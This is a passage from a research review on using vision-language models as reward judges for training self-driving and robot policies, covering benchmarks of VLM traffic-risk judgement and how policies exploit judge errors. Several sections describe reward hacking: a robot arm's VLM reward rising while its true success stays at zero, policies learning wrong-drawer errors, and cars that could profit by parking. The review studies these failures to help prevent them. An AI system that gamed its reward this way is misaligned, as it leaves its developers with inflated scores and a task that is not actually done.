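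Song and colleagues acknowledge that, because only one annotator labeled these pairs, nobody knows how often two people would agree on them. Judging whether a driver should have gone faster is also more subjective than judging whether VLM-RM's robot was kneeling.

The test contains very few of the dangerous trajectories that a driving reward most needs to detect. Every trajectory in it has perfect rule-based scores for everything except lane keeping and progress, so none involves an at-fault collision, a road departure or a red-light violation that the rules can recognise. Some may be unsafe in ways the rules miss, such as ignoring a stop sign, but DriveCritic's 76 per cent agreement on this set does not show whether it would reject a crash. Song and colleagues present DriveCritic as a complement to rule-based scores, which would still handle such cases, and they did not train a policy on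 its choices.

### VL-SAFE: safety scores for recorded driving

*VL-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM to grade recorded driving without first training it as a judge. The driving policy learns offline, from a fixed set of drives that an already trained agent made in CARLA, so it doesn't have to crash to learn. The VLM gives each recorded state a safety score p between 0 and 1. A world model then learns to predict what happens next, including reward, cost and p, and the policy trains on drives that the world model generates.

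The safety score isn't added to the reward. It determines how much weight the policy gives to reward and how much to cost, which covers events such as collisions. In the original version, the policy imitates each action with the weight

w = p · exp(β₁ · Aʳ) + (1 − p) · exp(−β₂ · Aᶜ)

Aʳ is the extra reward that the action should bring compared with the policy's usual behaviour, Aᶜ is the extra cost, and β₁ and β₂ are constants. An action with no extra reward or cost has a weight of 1. Suppose an action is both rewarding and risky, with Aʳ, Aᶜ, β₁ and β₂ all equal to 1. Its weight is 2.48 at a safety score of 0.9, so the policy learns to favour it, but only 0.60 at a score of 0.1, so the policy learns to avoid it.

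The original version took p from CLIP's similarity between an overhead image and a sentence about driving safely. A later revision, renamed VLM-SAFE, instead applies an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-VL model to the front-camera image. The prompt instructs the model to check whether anything blocks the view, list the road users and surroundings, and then rate the scene on a scale with described levels. An empty highway is 1.0, ordinary city traffic with a car at a safe distance ahead is 0.7, and a red light is 0.3. The model can also use values in between, and it gave 0.65 to a foggy mountain road with one car ahead and 0.35 to a slow approach to a red light.

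Qu and colleagues checked the scores against the simulator's cost signal rather than human ratings. The average score generally fell as cost rose. But above a cost of 0.9, where a collision is imminent or has already happened, the score could remain high, so the VLM's scores were least reliable in the most dangerous states.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The VLM is poor at recognising accidents in simulated images, and the expert driver rarely caused any, so in many of the recorded collisions another car hits the expert's from behind, out of the camera's view. To correct for this, they cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost exceeds 0.9. This relies on the simulator where the VLM fails, and recordings from real roads would need another source for that cost. The cap may also be too high. Under the original weighting, the risky action in the example still has a weight of 1.31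 at a score of 0.4, so the policy would favour it over a neutral one.

In the revised experiments, adding the VLM's scores to an otherwise similar method reduced average cost in all six driving tasks. On a four-lane road, for example, the cost fell from 21.6 to 18.8. If the scores had no effect and the tasks were independent, the chance of a reduction in all six would be about 1 in 64. Measured driving performance rose in four tasks and fell in two.

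The resulting drivers were still poor. On the four-lane road, the car reached its destination in 20 per cent of episodes. CQL, an offline method without a VLM, reached it in 59 per cent, with a cost of 24.4. The reduction in cost may come partly from driving less. In the original experiments, the navigation policy trained with CLIP's scores had much lower costs than the one trained without them, but it covered about 180 metres per episode instead of 305.

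As with DriveReward, the check on the scores used recorded states rather than those the policy reached during training. The offline method gives some protection against exploitation, because a constraint keeps the policy close to the recorded driver and so limits how far it can move toward wrongly scored states. But that driver was an expert who seldom crashed, so the same constraint leaves the world model few examples of danger to learn from.

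### RELACS: grades from simulated mistakes

A simulator can supply the missing accidents. In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues recorded CARLA drives along with counterfactual versions in which the car took a wrong turn or failed to brake. They trained a video model on the outcomes, including infractions and distance covered, so its grades are based on simulator results and don't require human preferences or VLM judgments.

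The model's scores correlated at 0.80 with the true scores on simulated test drives, and at 0.66 with the categories of expert driving, near-crash and crash on YouTube videos. The model overrated the worst driving, giving simulated segments with a true score below 0.2 an average of 0.37. Segments at the top of the scale received 0.99 on average.

On the YouTube videos, expert driving scored 0.92 on average, near-crashes 0.82 and crashes 0.54. Çakar and colleagues do not report training a policy on these scores. If these averages held during training, a policy would score 0.10 less than expert driving for a near-crash and 0.38 less for a crash, so most of the penalty would come only after a collision.

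## How well vision-language models judge traffic risk

Most of the studies described so far report how a policy drove after training, and few check how often the VLM judged the traffic correctly. Other researchers have tested VLMs on traffic directly, comparing their answers with human labels or with measured distances and speeds. Nearly all of these tests used generative VLMs, so the results apply most directly to systems such as DriveVLM-RL and VL-SAFE. CLIP has separate weaknesses that a better generative model does not fix.

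### Answers that do not depend on the image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 VLMs about street scenes, then repeated the questions with a black image in place of every photograph. Their benchmark, DriveBench, includes multiple-choice questions about how a particular road user is moving. With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. People scored 93.3 per cent with the photographs. Some of the models' scores, in per cent, were:

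| Model | With the photograph | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without the photograph as with it. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the models guess the movement from these details. LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B relied on the photographs. Without them, two of these three models did worse than random guessing, perhaps because they sometimes declined to answer.

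Reward prompts usually contain no coordinates, so a VLM would have less to guess from. If it ignored the picture, it would rate nearly every scene the same, and the policy would receive little more than a survival bonus. The VLM's explanations would not reveal this, because advice such as "maintain a safe distance" sounds sensible in almost any traffic.

### Crashes, near-crashes and levels of risk

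DriveBench consists mostly of ordinary traffic, whereas half the clips in DVBench show a crash or near-crash. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced DVBench in *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, using recordings from a study that fitted more than 3,300 American vehicles with cameras and sensors. The benchmark has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on five-second clips. They tested 14 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

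The best model answered 46.0 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among four options. The researchers then asked each question several times, moving the right answer to a different position each time, and gave credit only if the model chose it every time. The best score under this rule was 36.8 per cent, with explanations of driving terms added to the questions. Guessing would score only 0.4 per cent under the same rule.

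The stricter rule also shows how much a model's answer depends on the order of the options. MiniCPM-V, the best model on a single try, fell from 46.0 to 29.7 per cent. DriveVLM-RL uses Qwen3-VL to choose from a list of ten sentences, so a preference for certain positions could affect the reward. Shuffling the list for every query would turn that preference into random noise.

*NuRisk* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on a task closer to the one a reward requires. The models were shown sequences of overhead drawings covering 30 metres around the car and asked to rate the risk posed by each road user, from 0 for a collision to 5 for the lowest risk. A program calculated the correct levels from distance and time to collision. Picking one of the six levels at random would be right 17 per cent of the time.

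Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 33 per cent, but only when the prompt explained the safety measures and their thresholds. Without that explanation they scored 15 per cent. When the researchers also supplied positions, speeds and accelerations as text, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 92 per cent. The text turns the task largely into arithmetic, much as LORD's text version did, so the model's higher score is weak evidence of how well it reads images. The model could apply a rule for risk once it had the measurements, but it had difficulty getting them from the drawings.

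The published measures are hard to reconcile, however. One run of InternVL3-8B has an accuracy of 19 per cent and an average error of 0.33 levels, but if 81 per cent of its answers were wrong by at least one level, the average error would be at least 0.81. Accuracy may count missing answers as wrong while the average error leaves them out, so the 33 per cent could mix misjudged risk with failures to answer. For the same reason, Gemini's weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, is not enough to conclude that it ranks risks well.

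Training on driving examples helped in both studies. Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 25.1 to 36.0 per cent by training it on 2,880 questions, almost matching the best 72-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues' retrained 7-billion-parameter model reached 41 per cent on risk levels. These gains support DriveReward's approach of training the judge, though neither model is close to reliable.

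### Tests with models from 2026

DriveBench and DVBench tested models from 2024 or earlier, and generative VLMs have improved a great deal since then. Two tests from 2026 show which of the older weaknesses remain.

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell that danger is developing in videos cut before the accident. The car-crash set has 252 risky clips and 250 ordinary ones. The score is F1, which combines the share of "risk" answers that are correct with the share of risky clips that the model finds. Gemini-Flash-3 was the best model with 0.69, compared with 0.50 for random answers and 0.98 for people.

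A model that answered "risk" every time would have an F1 of about 0.67, higher than every other model in the results. But F1 gives no credit for recognising safe clips. A model that was right about 66 per cent of risky clips and 66 per cent of safe ones would have an F1 of only 0.66, even though its answers would give a policy far more information than a constant answer. The clips are also harder than average because the researchers deliberately included videos on which several VLMs disagreed.

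Shuffling or reversing the frames changed the car-crash score by only about 0.01. The test normally used one frame a second, and the risky clips last 1.4 seconds on average, so there were often few frames to reorder. But the models were almost as insensitive to order when the test was repeated at ten frames a second. A model that scores as well on reversed video is probably not judging whether a gap is closing.

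Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PaSBench-Video*, tested 13 models on when to give a warning. Every 0.3 seconds, the model received the latest three seconds of video and decided whether to warn. The instructions said that normal traffic was not a sufficient reason. In each of the 201 dangerous driving clips, annotators had marked the first frame that justified a warning and the start of the accident. The table gives results for five of the models, in per cent:

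| Model | Any warning at least 1 second before the accident | First warning after the danger appeared and at least 1 second before the accident | First warning also names the right danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.6 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2 | 16.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.7 | 19.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Gemini's first warning usually came before the danger was visible. Some of these early warnings may have been reasonable, because the annotators chose a later frame when in doubt. An early warning also does not necessarily harm a driving policy. The 105 driving clips without danger are a clearer test. Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one warning in 81.9 per cent of them, compared with 22.7 per cent of safe clips from homes and surveillance cameras. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic looks much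 like traffic just before an accident, whereas danger at home tends to look unusual.

A reward would depend on the share of moments at which the model warns, which is lower. Opus averaged 38.9 warnings per safe driving clip. The clips last 36 seconds on average, which allows about 119 queries, so it warned at about a third of the moments. That is still a high false-alarm rate for a signal meant to indicate when the car should slow down.

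The older findings about movement and distance therefore still seem to hold for models available in the first half of 2026. GPT-4o's result with black images is less certain because neither newer benchmark repeats that experiment.

### Which errors make a car too cautious or too bold

The effect of an error depends on its direction and on how the reward uses the model's answer. We assume below that a lower safety rating makes the car slow down, as in a system that turns the rating into a target speed. None of these benchmarks involved training a policy, so the effects on driving are predictions.

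A VLM that ignores speed and judges only the size of a gap gives the same middling rating whether the gap is closing or growing, so the reward is too permissive in the first case and too cautious in the second. In NuRisk, the commercial models scored zero when asked for distances to within half a metre and times to collision to within half a second. The retrained model scored between 26 and 34 per cent.

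Models must estimate depth in camera images, whereas overhead drawings show distances to scale. Overestimating the distance to a vehicle makes the reward permissive, and underestimating it makes the reward cautious. The best model passed 31 per cent of DVBench's questions about spatial relations, which use road video, under the strict rule. Those results do not separate overestimates from underestimates.

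Models also have trouble telling who caused an accident. The best DVBench score on cause and responsibility was 34 per cent, and Zeng and colleagues list "rear-end, striking" and "rear-end, struck" as answers too similar for the models to separate reliably. A reward with this fault would penalise a car equally for running into the vehicle ahead and for being hit from behind. When another car is following closely, the policy might then learn to brake too gently and risk hitting whatever is in front. Penalising the policy for every nearby collision would instead teach it to keep away from other traffic.

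Emergency vehicles are underrepresented in recordings of everyday driving, so *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests VLMs on 105 videos of encounters with them. The VLMs classify each video as normal, a near miss or a collision. Each video gets two predictions, and the more severe one counts. If each prediction wrongly reported danger in 20 per cent of normal videos, and the errors were independent, the combined answer would do so in 36 per cent. A reward built the same way would tend to overestimate risk. DriveVLM-RL has the opposite problem, because an ambulance would not trigger a call to Qwen3-VL.

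A VLM can also give a warning at the right time for the wrong reason. Zhao and colleagues examined 504 such warnings across all the subjects in PaSBench-Video. In 37 per cent, the model picked the wrong object of the right kind, such as a turquoise bus instead of the brown sedan pulling into the lane. In another 34 per cent, it named the wrong kind of object. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted these errors, so the shares depend on another model's judgment. If the reward uses only a danger rating, the mistake may be harmless at first, since the car should slow down either way. But once the bus has left, the rating may return to a safe level while the sedan is still there.

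A model that exaggerates danger makes the reward cautious, but it can also make the reward permissive, as missed danger does. If ordinary traffic already receives the lowest rating, a real hazard cannot lower it further, so the car drives slowly everywhere and has no additional reason to slow down for the hazard. Gemma-4-31B more simply missed danger. In 90 per cent of the dangerous clips it failed to give a warning at least a second ahead, so a reward based on its warnings would usually treat those moments as safe.

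### CLIP, negation and word order

Most rewards in this field come from CLIP models, which researchers generally use unchanged, apart from the retrained ones in *CLIP-RLDrive* and *Found-RL*. CLIP has problems with language, and one of them affects VLM-RL's positive goal, "the road is clear with no car accidents".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, which includes a test with negated captions and four options per question. Most CLIP models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best result was 39 per cent. SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer models that also place images and sentences in a common space, did no better, and neither did NegCLIP and ConCLIP, two retrained versions of CLIP.

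CLIP probably handles negation poorly because it has few chances in training to learn how "no" changes the meaning of the words after it. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), negation occurs in at most 0.7 per cent of captions, presumably because people seldom describe what a picture lacks. Generative VLMs usually answer simple yes-or-no questions about an image well, as Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. This does not help much in DriveVLM-RL, because CLIP still has to score "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles" even when Qwen3-VL selects it correctly.

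If CLIP largely ignores the "no" in VLM-RL's positive goal, a crash could match "car accidents" and keep the similarity to that goal high when it should fall. In a hypothetical case, the similarities to the positive goal and the collision sentence both start at 0.21, and danger raises the collision similarity to 0.23. If the similarity to the positive goal falls to 0.19, the contrast score is −0.02 and the target speed is a third of the maximum. If the word "accidents" keeps it at 0.21, the score is −0.01 and the target speed is two thirds of the maximum, twice as high for the same dangerous scene.

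CLIP's trouble with negation could explain why the similarity to the clear-road sentence hardly fell in VLM-RL's side-collision plot, but other causes could produce the same curve. The similarity did fall in the rear-end collision, so the word "accidents" did not dominate the score there. No published experiment links CLIP's trouble with negation to the behaviour of a driving policy. Researchers could first score the same frames against "the road is clear" and then train a policy with that shorter sentence.

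Another possible correction uses a direction in CLIP's vector space. Sammani and colleagues found evidence of a direction that corresponds to negation, and used it to make CLIP respond better to negated text without retraining. VLM-RL's two sentences never change, so their vectors would need correcting only once, which would add almost no computation to training. Researchers would still have to check that the correction works on pictures of traffic.

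LORD's sentence, "White car collides with a blue car", contains no negation, but its meaning depends on word order and on the relation between two objects. CLIP's training does little to teach it either, because the captions it has to tell apart seldom contain the same words in a different order. NegCLIP was retrained with shuffled words, and *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) mentions several other attempts to improve CLIP's handling of order, relations and attributes. These efforts suggest that the weakness is recognised, but they don't show how large it is for traffic scenes.

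For LORD, confusing "white car collides with a blue car" with "blue car collides with a white car" would do little harm, because the policy controls the white car and should avoid both collisions. It would be more serious if the model's score reflected the two coloured cars but not "collides with". A white car driving safely beside a blue one would then score almost as badly as a white car hitting it, and the reward would push the policy towards empty stretches of road. Such a reward would be too cautious in normal traffic and too permissive in the last metre before contact, where the score should change most.

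Ye and colleagues found that LORD's reward falls as the gap ahead shrinks, but a model that registered only closeness, not risk, would produce the same pattern. They could separate the two explanations with rendered images of the cars side by side, almost touching and in contact. The effect on LORD's policy is also untested.

### Photographs, drawings and rendered scenes

The benchmarks and the rewards often use different kinds of image. DriveBench, DVBench and the driving part of PaSBench-Video use footage from cameras on real vehicles. LORD scores a scene redrawn as rectangles, DriveMind scores a colour-coded map, and VLM-RL probably scores a rendered view from above. A VLM that recognises a near-crash in dashcam footage may not recognise one in the images used for rewards.

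NuRisk is the closest match, since its pictures are overhead drawings with different shapes and colours for different road users. Gao and colleagues chose drawings to remove the effects of poor light and hidden vehicles, and so test reasoning about risk separately from perception. The large improvement from adding text suggests that drawings create their own perception problem. A program has the distance between two coloured shapes as a number, such as 12 metres, but a VLM has to work out the scale and then track the shapes from one drawing to the next.

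Gao and colleagues did not test the same moments as both drawings and photographs, so their results do not show that VLMs judge drawings worse. They also did not test CLIP, and NegBench did not use overhead traffic scenes, so neither benchmark covers the combination of CLIP and an overhead picture that some rewards use.

Researchers could compare different kinds of picture directly and fairly easily in CARLA. They could save several thousand moments, render each one as a front-camera view, a realistic view from above and a coloured map, and get the time to collision from the simulator. If CLIP's scores tracked the time to collision in one kind of picture but not in another, researchers would know which to use before training any policy. The moments would have to include ordinary traffic as well as crashes, since most of a policy's rewards come from ordinary traffic.

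### Why accuracy can be a poor guide to a reward

A benchmark counts how often a VLM is right about separate clips. A policy learns from the differences between the scores that follow from its possible actions. A very inaccurate judge can get these differences right, and a fairly accurate one can get them wrong. Suppose two VLMs rate the safety of following another vehicle at two distances:

| Distance | Correct rating | First VLM | Second VLM |
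|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 metres | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The first VLM is wrong by 0.30 both times, but it still rewards the longer distance more, and by the right amount. The second is never wrong by more than 0.07 and would do much better on a benchmark, but its error changes with following distance, which the policy controls, so it rewards tailgating. The error might arise because a vehicle close ahead hides the rest of the traffic from the camera.

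Whether a constant error does harm depends on the reward formula. It can enlarge a survival bonus like LORD's or shift the target speed in VLM-RL, but *Found-RL* removes most of it by subtracting a running mean.

For example, if Opus's false alarms in PaSBench-Video came at random moments, they would slow learning but would not favour one manoeuvre over another. If they came mainly when the car was near a junction or a cyclist, they would give the policy an incentive to avoid those places or cross them differently. The average number of warnings per clip would be the same in both cases.

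A more informative benchmark would replay the same simulated moment with different actions and compare the VLM's ranking of the resulting drives with what happened in each. A VLM that ranked the drives correctly could be useful for training even if its ratings were all too low.

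## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect model judge

A benchmark measures a judge's errors on clips that the policy did not choose. Training favours behaviours that score well, including some that do so only because the judge overrates them. This happens even when the judge's errors are random.

### Picking the best of 1,000 behaviours

Suppose that each of 1,000 possible behaviours has a true value V, and the judge gives it the score S = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We pick the behaviour with the highest score.

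The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The true value V and the judge's error X have the same spread, so each contributes half of that score on average. The judge's error therefore averages 2.3 on the behaviour we picked, even though it averages 0 over the whole list.

Selection has still helped, because the average behaviour has a value of 0 and this one has 2.3. With a perfect judge, the search would have found one worth 3.24. Searching a million behaviours raises the winner's score to 6.9 and its true value to 3.4. With errors of this kind, more optimisation keeps improving the behaviour, but the score increasingly overstates the improvement.

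### Errors with heavy tails

That result depends on large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of about 1.7. The table therefore includes a normal error with the same standard deviation for comparison.

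| Distribution of the error | Best of 1,000: score | True value | Best of 1,000,000: score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Student's t, standard deviation 1.7 | 14 | 0.35 | 140 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the larger search finds a worse behaviour, because the top score almost always comes from one extreme error that is unrelated to V. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are independent of V and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score makes the average true value of the behaviours that reach it fall back to the average of the whole list. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

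A common safeguard is to penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted starting policy. The penalty usually depends on the KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies behave identically. This safeguard can fail when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy changes its behaviour in one episode out of 1,000, and in that episode the judge's score is 10,000 too high. The policy's average score rises by 10, but under the t-distribution above, the KL divergence is only about 0.02.

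Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Cosine similarity is bounded, and VLM-RL clips its score to a narrow band, so no single image can produce an enormous reward.

A judge with bounded or light-tailed errors can still be misleading if those errors depend on a behaviour's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that is accurate about very good and very bad behaviours but makes large errors, averaging zero, on behaviours with a true value between −1 and 1. A sufficiently high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre behaviour, because a large error on a mediocre behaviour is more likely than an exceptionally high true value.

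### A car influences the images that the VLM scores

In the list of 1,000 behaviours, each error is a single random draw. A driving policy receives a score at every step, for an image that depends on where it has driven, and similar images tend to get similar errors. The policy can therefore collect much the same error repeatedly, and a bound on the size of each error does not limit how often this happens. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the car drives for 900 steps, or one minute at 15 frames a second. If the errors were independent across steps, they would mostly cancel and their total would typically be about 0.3. A car parked for the same 900 steps where the VLM overrates the view by 0.01 would gain 9 in excess reward.

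If the score rises steadily as the car moves towards the kerb, training can lead it to such a place in small steps, so the car doesn't have to find one by luck. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research mostly on language models, notes that a judge's systematic mistake is exploitable only if the policy can reach the situation that triggers it. In one experiment it covers, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs after the policy discovered answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and 88 per cent of those answers were empty. An empty answer is easy to produce for any question, much as a car can stop on almost any road.

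### Is false praise worse than missed praise?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this in video games. (The first author is not the Huang of VLM-RL.) Their agents followed a list of written instructions, and a CLIP model retrained on expert play rewarded them when the game images matched the current instruction.

In Minigrid, where the agent has to visit objects in a set order, adding CLIP rewards to the game's own reward lowered the agent's score from 24.9 to 12.4 when CLIP judged one frame, and to 19.4 when it judged several. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states instead, with no VLM, raised the score to 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, agents received CLIP rewards even for falling off cliffs.

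To separate false praise from missed praise, the researchers replaced CLIP with simulated judges that read the player's position from the game. Every agent in this table also had an exploration bonus:

| Simulated judge in Montezuma's Revenge | Success rate | Learning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for merely getting close to a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
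| Rewards for instructions completed in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The last agent kept walking towards the exit, which was the final instruction, without first fetching the key. Huang and colleagues treat the first row as the extreme case of missed praise, since the agent in that row never receives any, and conclude that false praise is more harmful than missed praise.

That conclusion depends on the exploration bonus, which was enough to solve the task by itself. When the bonus was removed, the agent never succeeded on its own but succeeded every time it was given correct rewards. Failing to reward good behaviour therefore does little harm only when the agent has another way to learn.

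The distinction between missed and undeserved rewards is also less clear in driving, because one mistake can cause both. Under VLM-RL's formula, a false alarm lowers the target speed, which reduces the reward for a moving car and raises it for a parked one. A reward such as LORD's, which is lower for every dangerous-looking image, doesn't have this effect.

The study also found that a reward model can do well on test examples and still train poor agents. In Crafter, a survival game, about 98 per cent of the rewards that the retrained CLIP models gave on test examples were correct. Yet agents trained on these models' scores did much worse than agents with only the game's reward (9.4 and 10.8 against 16.8). Huang and colleagues blame the unfamiliar situations that agents reach during training. The instructions also contributed, because they didn't cover what to do when zombies attacked.

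### Scores that rise while the task fails

The clearest example of a policy exploiting its judge comes from a simulated robot arm. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fit a nut onto a peg, using only Qwen3-VL's judgements of success from video as the reward. Over five training runs, this reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. Qwen3-VL often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

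*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that generate video of robots at work. When trained on general-purpose video scores, these models produced some videos that scored highly without showing the task completed.

Adding a correct reward does not always solve the problem. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, trained a simulated arm on ten tasks such as opening a door or closing a drawer. The correct reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and most of the experiments used LIV, a model that compares images with text as CLIP does but is designed for robots. The average success rates over five runs were:

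| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Correct reward only | 37% |
| VLM score only | 0% |
| Both | 28% |
| Both, sharing each episode with an agent trained only on the correct reward | 54% |
| The same, with the VLM score adjusted during training | 76% |

On the door task, the arm succeeded half the time when trained with the correct reward, but it never succeeded when the LIV score was added. The policy moved the gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. An image-text score can reward the visible result of an action even if the action hasn't happened. Since the arm never opened the door, it never received the correct reward, which might have redirected it.

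CLIP did less harm in the same experiment but gave no real benefit. With CLIP's score and the correct reward together, the arm succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

### When success and failure rise together

Anyone who checked the success rate in the nut experiment would have noticed the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that is harder to notice, in which the policy gets better at its task but also learns a specific mistake.

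They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy had first learned from demonstrations, and they then trained it further on scores from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, two models built to judge robot videos. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The table gives the starting rates and the changes in percentage points:

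| Training reward | Right drawer opened | Task failed and wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer was much better at telling successes from obvious failures than from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. When one success and one failure were picked at random, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

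The mathematics of the KL penalty explains why this matters. If an outcome has probability p under the starting policy and earns reward r, the best policy under a penalty of strength β gives it a probability proportional to

p · exp(r/β)

Suppose that successes score 0.80, wrong drawers 0.75 and all other failures 0.20, with β = 0.5. Starting from roughly the rates in the table, successes rise from 17 to 34 per cent and wrong drawers from 14 to 25 per cent. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score lower than successes, because they replace other failures that score much lower.

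This gives researchers a test to run before training. They let the starting policy act, sort the results by outcome and compare the scores of outcomes that can replace one another. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements of coloured cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the error rate from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement they had identified, but not in the other two.

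The result qualifies a more optimistic finding in *RoboReward* (2026), that judges which were more accurate on recorded attempts also trained better policies, in simulation and on real robots. Both findings can be true. Training on RoboReward-8B did raise the success rate in the drawer task, but wrong-drawer errors rose twice as much, and the success rate alone does not show this.

### What transfers to driving

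The mechanism should transfer, because it requires only that the VLM gives similar scores to a good outcome and a bad one, and that the policy can produce both. For example, a car might usually hesitate at a junction. If the VLM scores crossing on red as highly as crossing on green, and hesitating much lower, training will make both kinds of crossing more frequent. The car will complete more routes, and researchers will see only an improvement unless they count red-light violations.

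The effect sizes from the robot studies do not transfer to driving. The robot tasks have a definite end that a simulator can check, and the studies usually scored a whole attempt at once. Driving rewards typically arrive at every step, so a parked car can repeatedly collect reward from the same judging error. But a crash usually ends the episode, and most driving systems add reward terms for speed or lane position, so a car would gain no reward from some judging errors that a robot could exploit.

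A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no driving study that plots a VLM's reward against an independent measure of safety throughout training, and no documented case of a driving policy exploiting a learned driving score. This is weak evidence that exploitation is rare, because few researchers seem to have made the measurements that would reveal it.

The closest case in the studies above is the PPO car in *CLIP-RLDrive*, which received more reward with the CLIP bonus but completed fewer turns. Incomplete training could also explain that result. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues trained a policy on DriveReward's predictions, the benchmark's own driving score also rose. But they compared only the start and end of training, and an average score can rise while one kind of violation becomes more common.

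Driving policies have exploited rewards that did not come from a VLM. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves, and found reward hacking at traffic lights. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated road users that could be steered towards a chosen kind of behaviour. It reports that 76 per cent of the steered agents in an early version stalled, which inflated the measure of how well they responded to a speed setting.

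Some designers try to close such loopholes in advance. The benchmark used in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but checks the car's position only at three and five seconds. A planner could therefore swerve in between without lowering its score. For training, the paper checks the position every second instead.

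### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly for driving with little new technology. They would train several policies on a VLM reward in CARLA, save a copy of each at regular intervals, and run every copy on the same routes. For each copy, they would record the VLM's average score, the distance covered, collisions, red-light violations and the shortest time to collision. They would also have people label a random sample of images from these runs.

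The labels would help to separate inherited error from exploitation. If the judge were equally inaccurate on images from the first and last copies, that would suggest inherited error. If its scores grew steadily more generous than the labels while safety stalled or declined, that would suggest exploitation. Training a second group of policies on the simulator's measured time to collision would show which changes happen even with an accurate signal.

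Each copy would have to drive much further than it would in a test on ten short routes. At 0.4 collisions per kilometre, roughly the rate of VLM-RL's car in training, a copy would have about 40 collisions in 100 kilometres. That is enough to distinguish this rate from half that rate. Covering the distance at 17 kilometres per hour takes about six hours of simulated driving.

### What each remedy blocks

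VLM-RL multiplies the VLM's term by measures of the car's own state, including lane position and heading. A low measure shrinks the whole reward, including the VLM's errors, which blocks exploits that require bad lane position or heading. The multiplication does not block parking in the middle of the lane, following too closely or driving through a red light, because the measures describe only the car itself.

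A large enough collision penalty blocks exploits that end in contact. Suppose the VLM overrates close following by 0.02 per step, which adds 18 to the reward over a minute of 900 steps. With a penalty of 100, close following increases the expected reward as long as it adds less than 18 percentage points to the risk of a crash in that minute. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the limit to 1.8 points but also gives the agent more reason not to drive at all. If the simulated traffic seldom brakes hard, close following may cause hardly any crashes, and the penalty won't discourage it.

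Still, a collision penalty should be more useful than the correct reward was in FuRL's door task. The robot could learn nothing from that reward until it opened the door, whereas an agent that drives badly crashes often and so receives the penalty early in training.

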